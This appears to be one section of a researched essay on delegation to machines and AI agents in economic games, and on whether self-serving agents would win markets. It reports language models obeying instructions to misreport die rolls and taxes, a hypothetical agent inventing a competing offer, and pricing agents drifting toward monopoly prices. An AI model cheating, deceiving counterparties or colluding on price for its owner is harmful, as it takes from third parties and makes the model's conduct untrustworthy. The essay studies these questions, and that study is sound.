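The agents failed mainly because they were inaccurate. With three amounts, the average pot in the first game was about 92, well above the target of 80, but totals varied widely from group to group. Four people playing for themselves who see 74 coins in the pot before the last round can add the missing 6. An agent follows its table, which had no entry for the round number, so it couldn't be set to pay whatever was missing at the end.

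Narrowly missing the target is worse than giving nothing. A group that puts in 78 of its 160 coins has 82 left and a 50% chance of losing them, so it keeps 41 on average. A group that gives nothing keeps 80 on average, as much as a group that hits the target exactly. Machines set to contribute can therefore leave everybody worse off than machines set to give nothing if the group falls just short.

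### Whether giving to the pot was generous

The size of the risk affects what we can infer about someone's motives from their contribution. In both games, a person's fair share of the target is 20, which leaves them with 20 if the group succeeds. In Brussels, somebody who gave nothing would keep 40 if the others reached the target, but only 4 on average if they didn't. Even if a fair contribution guaranteed success, giving nothing would pay better only if the others had more than a 44% chance of reaching the target alone, so a selfish student could easily decide to contribute.

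In the online game, a player who gave nothing would keep 40 coins if the group succeeded and 20 on average if it failed, so giving nothing never earned less on average than giving the fair share. The online contributions are therefore better evidence that people will instruct a machine to help others, although a cautious person might also contribute because they prefer a fairly safe 20 coins to an even chance of 40 or nothing.

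After the first online game, participants learned that they would play again with the same group and could reprogram their agents. Delegators whose group had failed gave more in the second game. Among people playing for themselves, groups that had failed gave much less than groups that had succeeded. Terrucha and colleagues suggest that delegators decide in a "cold" state, without the anger of watching someone hold back money. But only seven of the groups playing for themselves had failed, so this contrast rests on very few cases. Delegators could also see how the others had programmed their agents, and may have been more forgiving because they could tell that a low contribution was a mistake.

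Only 16 of the 284 delegators in their tables programmed an agent that always gave the same amount. The rest made its behaviour depend on the others' contributions, the amount in the pot, or both. A self-protective car, by contrast, follows an unconditional order. When people can write more detailed instructions, they seem to want something between unconditional self-protection and unconditional sacrifice, like the drivers in virtual reality who would die for five people but not for two.

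### Four games with one other player

Inês Terrucha and Nils Köbis have since compared several games in one research programme. RC Trust (2026), a research centre in Germany, described the first results after Terrucha presented them at a conference. The researchers preregistered the study and designed it for 3,200 participants. Participants face three situations: deciding for themselves, having to delegate to an AI system, and choosing whether to delegate.

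The study includes four kinds of machine. Participants write rules for one, set a goal for another, choose training data for a third and write a prompt for the fourth, a large language model. In every case they control what the machine is supposed to do.

In the dictator game, one person decides how much money to share with another, who has no say. Delegating made people more generous. In the other three games, both players choose whether to cooperate, and delegating made people cooperate less. The table shows invented payoffs to you, in pounds, for these games.

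| Game | Both cooperate | Only you cooperate | Only the other player cooperates | Neither cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Stag hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Snowdrift | 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can catch a hare alone. In the snowdrift game, two drivers are stuck behind the same snowdrift. Each would prefer that the other shovel, but would rather shovel alone than stay stuck.

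A drop in cooperation doesn't mean the same thing in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting always earns you more, so less cooperation looks like more selfishness. In the stag hunt with these payoffs, a selfish player should cooperate if the other player is more than two-thirds likely to do so. So a player who doubts that the other player's machine will cooperate may hunt the hare out of caution.

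Doubt can't easily explain all the results. In the snowdrift game, a selfish player who expects the other to do nothing should shovel, so greater doubt should have produced more cooperation. A loss of concern for the other player would explain less cooperation in all three games, but it should also have made people less generous in the dictator game, and they became more generous.

Some delegators may also have set their machines badly. Suppose a fifth of them in effect chose at random. If 30% of people shared their money when deciding for themselves, 34% would do so through a machine, and a cooperation rate of 70% would drop to 66%. Careless instructions would raise low rates and lower high ones, which would look like a change in people's values. RC Trust's account gives the direction of each effect but not the rates, so we can't tell from it whether this happened.

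The paper reports that participants treated delegation as a way to earn money. They were more likely to delegate again if the machine had earned them more, and less likely if they had done better by playing for themselves.

### Asking a machine to report a die roll

The most striking evidence of selfish instructions is a study of cheating that Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025. The team included Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan, who had worked on the original car surveys. *People are more likely to act dishonestly when delegating tasks to AI* (Petrova, 2025) describes the experiments.

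Participants saw the result of a die roll and earned a bonus that rose with the number they reported. If the bonus were 10 cents per spot, an honest person would earn 35 cents on average and someone who always claimed a six would earn 60 cents. One group reported the rolls themselves. The other three had a simple machine report for them and gave it different kinds of instructions.

| Who reported the roll | Participants who stayed honest |
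|---|---|
| The participant | about 95% |
| A machine following the participant's rule for each possible roll | about 75% |
| A machine trained on honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest data, as the participant chose | about 50% |
| A machine with a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | 12 to 16% |

Careless answers can't explain much of the drop in honesty. If everyone else had been as honest as the people who reported for themselves, nearly three-quarters of those choosing training data would have had to pick at random to bring honesty down to 50%. A second experiment, in which people could choose whether to delegate, gave very similar results among those who delegated.

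Köbis and colleagues think that a vague goal lets people profit from a lie without having to order one. Somebody who writes "if the die shows 2, report 6" knows exactly what they are asking for, while somebody who turns a dial towards profit can leave the details to the machine. But people may also have taken the dial as a sign that profit was a legitimate aim, since the researchers offered it as a setting. People who reported their own rolls got no such hint. The dial led to far more cheating in the study, but it is hard to say how much of this came from vagueness and how much from apparent permission.

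In later experiments, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human and a large language model. They didn't ask the language model for significantly more cheating than the human, though they did ask it for slightly more cheating in a version about declaring income for a tax that went to charity. So when people have to put their wishes into words, it seems to matter little whether they are writing to a person or a machine.

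About half the human agents reported honestly even when told to cheat fully, although they would have earned more by obeying. The language models almost always obeyed in the die-roll task and usually did in the tax task. Warnings made the models cheat less, and the most effective was a strongly worded ban on the specific kind of cheating, placed at the end of the user's own instructions. A machine can therefore serve its user at others' expense because it is more obedient than a person would be, even if the user's wishes are no more selfish than before.

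### What might explain the differences

In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) still consider it an open question whether delegating to AI makes people more or less cooperative and honest. Their co-authors include Tom Lenaerts, who worked on both collective-risk experiments, and Iyad Rahwan, who worked on the cheating study.

| Game | Instructions | Who loses if people are selfish | Effect of using a machine |
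|---|---|---|---|
| Air conditioning | program | everybody | more cooperation |
| Common pot, three amounts | table of responses | the group | larger contributions |
| Dictator game | rules, goal, data or prompt | one other person | more generosity |
| Prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt, snowdrift | rules, goal, data or prompt | the other player | less cooperation |
| Die roll | rules, data or dial | the researchers | less honesty |

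All the delegators in the table gave their instructions in advance, so deciding early can't by itself explain the differences between them. But its effect may depend on the situation. In a hot car, it removes a temptation, while in the die-roll task it removes the moment when someone has to look at a 2 and call it a 6, which most people are too honest to do. A buyer choosing a crash program doesn't have to see the pedestrian or feel the fear of dying.

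There is better evidence that it matters how explicit the instructions are, because Köbis and colleagues compared several kinds in the same task. This explanation also fits the first two games in the table, where people had to spell out what the machine should do and were more cooperative. But honesty dropped by 20 percentage points even with explicit rules. Terrucha and Köbis used all four kinds of instructions in all four of their games, so separate results for each kind would help settle how much explicitness matters.

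If the die-roll result carries over to cars, the 2015 surveys may have underestimated the demand for self-protective ones. Respondents read exactly who would die, so their answers were close to explicit rules. A dealer would more likely offer a setting with a name like "maximum family protection", which a buyer could choose without picturing ten people on a crossing.

People may also behave better when they can see who will bear the loss. Delegators became more generous in the dictator game, where the decision is entirely about one other person, whereas the money in the die-roll task came out of a research budget. However, delegators cooperated less in the prisoner's dilemma, which also has an identifiable victim. Unlike the recipient in the dictator game, that victim can also exploit you, so defecting may be partly self-defence. A single crash dilemma is more like the dictator game, because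 a pedestrian can't exploit a passenger in this way. But other car owners can exploit you by buying self-protective cars while you buy a utilitarian one.

People can learn opposite lessons from experience in different games. Someone whose machine defects in a prisoner's dilemma sees that it earns more and has a reason to let it keep defecting. Someone whose group just misses the target in a collective-risk game loses money and has a reason to give more next time. Past experience also influenced how people programmed their cars in the air-conditioning experiments. The owner of a self-protective car would probably never learn from its crash program, because it might never run, so they would have to rely on advertising, news reports and imagination.

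### Choosing between a selfish and a considerate delegate

Most of these experiments compare people who delegate with people who act for themselves. Testing the claim that people will choose machines that serve them at others' expense would require letting people choose between delegates, and the results could differ.

A manufacturer who wants to know which machines will sell needs to know what share of people choose each kind. How much people's behavior changes when they delegate to a machine is of little use. Suppose that 40% of people cooperate when they act for themselves and 55% program their machine to cooperate. Delegation has made people more considerate, but 45% of the machines are still selfish. In another game, honesty might drop from 95% to 75% when people delegate, but most of them would still have chosen an honest machine.

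By that measure, too, the results vary widely, and no single figure can describe how often people choose a selfish delegate. Of the 48 Brussels students who built an agent, only four made one that never gave anything, while 31% made one that always gave the fair share and 41% made one that gave when the others weren't giving enough. In the die-roll task, about a quarter of people cheated when they had to write the rules, and more than four-fifths cheated when they used the dial. In the injury-risk experiments of de Melo and colleagues, most participants programmed their own car to hit the wall and spare the pedestrians.

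The Brussels students who picked a ready-made agent came closest to making a buyer's choice, because one of the five agents on offer never gave anything. Fernández Domingos and colleagues compared their choices with a model based on how people had played for themselves. The students picked the agent that always gave 4 and the reciprocal agent more often than the model predicted, and the agent that gave nothing less often. But with a 90% risk of losing everything, the agent that gave nothing could easily have lost money for the student who picked it, whereas a self-protective car has no such drawback for its owner.

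Research on human delegates is a harder test. In a version of the dictator game that Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber published in 2010, people could choose an agent to decide how much they gave away. They tended to choose the agents who gave the least, and recipients got less than when people decided for themselves. A selfish agent clearly earned people more money, and they could choose one without personally refusing to share. In some studies of negotiation and trading, people also designed software agents that bargained more selfishly than people usually do face to face.

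On the other hand, Corazzini, Cotton and Reggiani found that delegating to people raised contributions in games where a group had to reach a target. Human delegates, like artificial ones, therefore seem to do more good when everybody needs the group to succeed than when one person's gain is another's loss, as in a crash dilemma for a buyer who never walks near traffic.

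## What carries over from cars to AI agents

The inference from the car surveys to AI agents has five steps:

1. People approve of considerate machines and want everyone to have them.
2. For their own use, they prefer a machine that favours them at other people's expense.
3. They can tell a considerate machine from a self-serving one.
4. Sellers offer both.
5. So self-serving agents win the market.

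Even a mild preference for saving money could be enough to make people choose AI agents that favor their owners. Suppose an agent negotiates 200 purchases a year, and a self-serving one saves its owner an extra $5 on each. That is worth $1,000 a year, compared with about $1 a year for self-protective crash programming in the earlier illustration. Each of the 200 sellers loses $5 and never meets the buyer. A company could advertise the savings without mentioning that they came from the sellers.

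*Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) cites a related argument by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks. He argues that an AI with few moral constraints has a competitive advantage because it can behave well when that is useful and still take profitable actions that a constrained AI would refuse.

But an agent that buys or negotiates differs from a crash program in several ways, and not all of them favour the argument.

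| | Crash program | Agent that buys or negotiates |
|---|---|---|
| What the owner stands to lose | their life | usually money or time |
| How often it matters | perhaps never | perhaps every day |
| Who is harmed | a few people on the road | the other party, or many people who each lose a little |
| Whether both sides can gain | no | often |
| Whether the other side can respond | no | it can refuse, retaliate or warn others |

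### What people would approve of and prefer

People who think a car should sacrifice its passenger to save ten pedestrians may not think an AI agent should show the same concern for the other side when it bargains. A woman selling her flat expects her estate agent to push for a high price and to keep quiet about the lowest offer she would accept. The buyer expects this too. If people feel the same way about AI agents, they approve of everyone having one that favours its owner, so there is no gap between what they approve of and what they buy. They would probably still object to an agent that lied about a leaking roof, so a survey would have to ask about specific kinds of conduct.

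An agent can also serve its owner without harming anyone. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three. Each player privately valued the colours differently, so a good trade benefited both sides. In each of three games, players could use a different kind of AI help: an advisor that suggested offers, a coach that commented on the player's own offers, and a delegate that traded for them. When some players used the delegate, those who weren't using AI help earned 21.6% more from trading, because the delegate proposed better trades than people did.

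A trade can leave both sides better off, while a self-protective car does not help the pedestrian. But the buyer and seller still have conflicting interests over the price. If the seller would accept $80 and the buyer would pay $100, both gain from any price in between, but each extra dollar for one side comes from the other. The chip game doesn't show how people would choose between a hard bargainer and a fair one, because all the AI help came from the same model. When asked which kind of help they preferred, 44% chose the advisor and 19% the delegate. Many people apparently want to make the decision themselves, which would make the agent's disposition less important.

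There is some evidence that people choose AI systems that please them. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports an experiment in which 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging system, then picked the one they most wanted to keep talking to. The sycophantic system was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who picked it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Nobody else lost anything by their choice, so the result doesn't show that people want a system that takes advantage of others. A company might equally win customers with an agent that flatters its owner and treats everyone else fairly.

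### Building an agent that favours its owner

Sellers can offer a choice only if they can build agents with reliably different dispositions. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, tried to do this with OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o. They first had the unmodified model play a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's move before choosing. GPT-4o cooperated 97% of the time as first mover, compared with 30% for people in an earlier study, and it hardly responded to changes in the payoffs. Two small OpenAI reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, almost never cooperated. An owner who switched models could therefore unintentionally get an agent that negotiates very differently.

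Instructions that described GPT-4o as self-interested didn't make it play that way consistently. Lu and colleagues therefore trained two new versions, each on 400 worked examples of the game. The self-interested version learned to maximise its own expected payoff. The moral version learned to give equal weight to that payoff and to what it would earn if the other player acted as it did.

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. If both players choose at once and there is a 30% chance that the other cooperates, defecting earns 2.2 on average and cooperating earns 0.9, so a self-interested player defects. If the other player made the same choice, defecting would earn 1 and cooperating would earn 3. The moral player averages the two payoffs for each choice, which gives 1.6 for defecting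 and 1.95 for cooperating, and therefore cooperates.

Lu and colleagues then put questions from Studies 1 and 3 of the 2015 surveys to all three versions, 200 times each. In Study 1, every version always answered that the sacrifice was moral. The unmodified GPT-4o's answers seemed to favor others over itself. It predicted that cars would protect their passenger in 11% of runs when it was the imagined passenger, and in 49% when somebody else was.

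The versions differed more in Study 3, which asked about buying. The table shows average willingness to buy each car, on a scale from 0 to 100. The human figures for the utilitarian car are readings from the chart in the *Science* paper.

| Car and companion | GPT-4o | Self-interested version | Moral version | People in 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian, with a family member | 66 | 20 | 66 | 27 |
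| Utilitarian, with a coworker | 71 | 87.5 | 67 | 36.5 |
| Self-protective, with a family member | 14 | 0 | 7 | 46 |
| Self-protective, with a coworker | 21 | 1 | 2 | 41 |

On average, the self-interested version was much less willing to buy the utilitarian car when a family member rode along, which looks like the human pattern. But its answers varied as much as is mathematically possible for an average of 20, so the model must have answered 100 in a fifth of the runs and 0 in the rest. It also gave the self-protective car 0 every time, which means it rejected both cars in four-fifths of the runs.

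A purely selfish person would want the self-protective car whoever was sitting beside them. The model didn't answer that way, so either the selfishness it learned in the game didn't extend to cars, or OpenAI's earlier safety training overrode it. When the same version moved second in the original game, it never returned the other player's cooperation, although its answers about cars would have led people to expect a generous negotiator. People may be more consistent than this, but the argument from car surveys to AI agents assumes that they are, and the surveys didn't test that assumption.

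In another experiment, two copies of the same version set prices for competing products over 300 rounds. Ordinary competition would lead to a price of about 1.47, and a single company that owned both products would charge 1.93. When the instructions emphasised long-run profit, the unmodified GPT-4o charged the most, close to the monopoly price. The self-interested version charged less, and the moral version charged the least. Lu and colleagues ran each pairing only three times under each set of instructions, so the ranking is tentative. Still, the unmodified GPT-4o had also been very cooperative in the prisoner's dilemma. Cooperating with a rival on price means charging customers more, so a buyer who asks for a "considerate" agent has to specify whose interests it should consider.

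### Recognising a self-serving agent

Unlike the owner of a self-protective car, someone who uses an agent every day gets plenty of feedback, but it is mostly about how well the agent serves them. They see that they paid $85 for a $100 jacket, but not that the agent invented a competing offer to get the discount. If they keep whichever agent saves them the most money, they may end up with one that benefits them at other people's expense, without deciding to be selfish. The argument's conclusion would then hold even if buyers couldn't tell which agents do this.

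People dealing with someone else's agent may also misjudge it. *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (Petrova, 2026) describes experiments by Fabian Dvorak and colleagues in which over 3,000 people played five games for money. In each pair, ChatGPT could make one player's decision. ChatGPT's choices were mostly cooperative, but partners who knew it was deciding expected it to be selfish, so they trusted and cooperated less, and both sides earned less. *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas* (Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2021), an early account of the Brussels experiments, also reports that people expected artificial agents to contribute less than humans.

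If others assume that every agent is selfish, an owner will face suspicion whichever agent they choose, so they might as well choose a selfish one. They could also hide that they are using an agent. In Dvorak's experiments, partners who were unsure whether a machine was involved behaved as they would with a person. Players who could let ChatGPT decide for them did so about 40% of the time, and more often when the other player wouldn't know.

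### What developers let users choose

Carmakers in Germany may not sell a car that ranks its passengers above people outside. AI developers set many of their own limits, which Ao and Wu compare briefly:

- OpenAI's Model Spec contains rules that neither businesses nor users can override, and other behaviour that they can customise.
- Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models combines fixed "hard constraints" with behaviour that businesses and users can adjust.
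- Google lets companies that build on its Gemini models change the filters for harassment, hate speech, and sexual and dangerous content, but always blocks certain core harms.
- xAI's Acceptable Use Policy emphasises the user's control, within legal, safety and other limits.

All four developers leave users some freedom within outer limits. These limits matter most for serious harm, but the argument about self-serving agents is mostly about small, legal harms. A shop owner might tell an agent to demand a 20% discount from a supplier that is close to bankruptcy. Another user might want the agent to bluff about having a better offer. It is unclear how far each developer lets users go in such cases, and therefore how self-serving an agent users can choose.

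Companies that build products on these models can also change the models' disposition. Lu and colleagues used OpenAI's training service to make their self-interested version. The retraining caused no clear decline on four standard tests of safety and accuracy, so a company that relied on such tests might not notice that an agent had become a more selfish negotiator.

### How the other side responds

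In the payoff model for cars, a self-protective car gives its owner the same advantage whatever other people do, but a negotiator's results depend on how the other side reacts. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) studied such reactions with 1,152 students in China in *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*. The machine penalty in the title is people's tendency to cooperate less with machines than with other people.

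Participants played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma for money, with a new partner each time. The partners exchanged four messages before choosing. Some participants played against other people, and the rest played against agents based on GPT-4 with one of three personas. The cooperative agent aimed to help its partner, the selfish agent aimed to maximise its own score, and the fair agent balanced its own interest against the joint interest, giving slightly more weight to its own.

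People cooperated with fair agents about as often as with other people. They cooperated significantly less with cooperative agents, and less still with selfish ones. Fair agents mostly cooperated but sometimes broke a promise to cooperate, usually to avoid being exploited or ending up with less than their partner. Cooperative agents always kept their promises, and people often took advantage of them. This fits a review of more than 160 experiments, described by Han and colleagues, which found that people act more selfishly towards computer players and can learn to exploit them.

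These results suggest that buyers could choose a fair agent, not just a selfish or self-sacrificing one. An owner may do better with a fair agent than with one that always cooperates, and other people may prefer dealing with it too. But it won't necessarily earn more than a selfish agent. With the payoffs above, an agent that always cooperates earns 1.8 on average if 60% of people cooperate with it, while an agent that always defects earns the same if only 20% do. A fair agent must therefore attract much more cooperation than a selfish one to earn more.

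Every round of the experiment was with a new partner, which favors a selfish agent because nobody can avoid it next time. But a supplier who deals with the same agent every month can stop offering discounts after the first broken promise. Participants also played against the agents rather than choosing one to act for them.

### When moral AI undermines its own demand

Ao and Wu built a mathematical model of what happens when people choose between two free AIs. The "moral AI" can only cooperate, while the "unconstrained AI" lets its user cooperate or defect. People meet at random, see which AI the other person has, and then play a prisoner's dilemma once.

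There are two types of people. Selfish people care only about money. Conditional cooperators also get satisfaction from mutual cooperation, so they want to cooperate if the other side is likely to. Nobody can see another person's type.

Ao and Wu illustrate the model with the same payoffs as above and add 3 points of satisfaction for conditional cooperators when both sides cooperate. Without AI, a conditional cooperator who expects a share *x* of people to cooperate gets 6*x* from cooperating and 1 + 4*x* from defecting, so she cooperates only if *x* is at least one half. If 40% of people are conditional cooperators, they all defect out of caution, and everyone earns 1.

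Moral AI changes this by making a promise to cooperate believable. At a share of 40%, the model predicts the following behaviour among 100 people. The last column leaves out the satisfaction.

| People | AI they choose | What they do | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 conditional cooperators | moral | always cooperate | 1.20 |
| 12 conditional cooperators | unconstrained | cooperate only with users of moral AI | 1.56 |
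| 60 selfish people | unconstrained | always defect | 2.12 |

If all 40 conditional cooperators used moral AI, everyone with an unconstrained AI would be selfish, and promising to cooperate with them would only cost money. So some conditional cooperators choose unconstrained AI instead, until the two options are equally attractive. Everybody earns more than the 1 they had before, but selfish people gain the most because they exploit users of moral AI.

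Ao and Wu then assume that whichever type earns more becomes more common over time. Selfish people spread, conditional cooperators have fewer partners worth committing to, and demand for moral AI falls. It reaches zero when the share of conditional cooperators has dropped to

(*P* − *S*)/(*R* + *b* − *S*).

Here *R* is the payoff when both cooperate, *P* the payoff when neither does, *S* the payoff to a lone cooperator and *b* the extra satisfaction. With these numbers the share is 1/6. Everyone then defects and earns 1 again. Without moral AI, everyone would have earned 1 from the start, and the share of conditional cooperators would have stayed at 40%.

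The result holds under small changes in the assumptions. If people see the other side's AI only 80% of the time, moral AI is less useful and the decline stops earlier, at about 21%. If a user of moral AI can get around the constraint 10% of the time, moral AI stays attractive for longer and the decline continues to about 16%.

Ao and Wu's model also supports the conclusion that considerate agents lose, but for a different reason. In the argument from cars, they lose because buyers prefer self-serving agents. In the model, many people want the considerate agent, but its success gradually reduces the number who do. This decline depends on people becoming more selfish because selfish people earn more from dealings between agents. Ao and Wu offer no data for that assumption, and the change may take generations or never happen.

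The assumption that people must deal with whomever they meet matters more for ordinary commerce. Ao and Wu relax it by letting either side walk away after seeing the other's AI. In one possible outcome, everyone, including selfish people, uses moral AI and refuses to deal with anyone who doesn't. They all earn 3, and selfish people have no advantage. Pedestrians can't refuse to meet a self-protective car, so car buyers face no similar pressure.

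Walking away doesn't guarantee this outcome, because selfish people still do better in some of the model's cases. One difficulty is getting started, when few people use moral AI. If walking away yields 0.5 and only a tenth of people use moral AI, those users average 0.75 when they refuse to deal with everyone else, less than they would get if everybody defected.

To refuse self-serving agents, people also need to be able to recognise them. Ao and Wu mention the Agent2Agent Protocol, a standard in which an agent presents a card describing its provider, version and capabilities. The card doesn't certify how the agent's behaviour is constrained, so a self-serving agent could present one too.

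### The missing experiment

It is unclear whether anyone has let people choose between an agent openly described as selfish and one described as considerate. Students in Brussels made a similar choice when they picked a ready-made agent, but the experimenters never described any of the agents as fair or unfair.

A direct test could let people choose between a self-serving agent and a considerate one to bargain for them with real money, after telling them how much each usually earns and how much it costs the other side. Some of the people on the other side would know which agent they faced and could refuse to deal with it, and some pairs would meet repeatedly. If most people chose the self-serving agent only when nobody could identify or refuse it, disclosure might be enough to protect considerate agents in ordinary trade. Disclosure would do less for people outside the deal, such as customers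 who pay higher prices because two sellers' agents cooperate.
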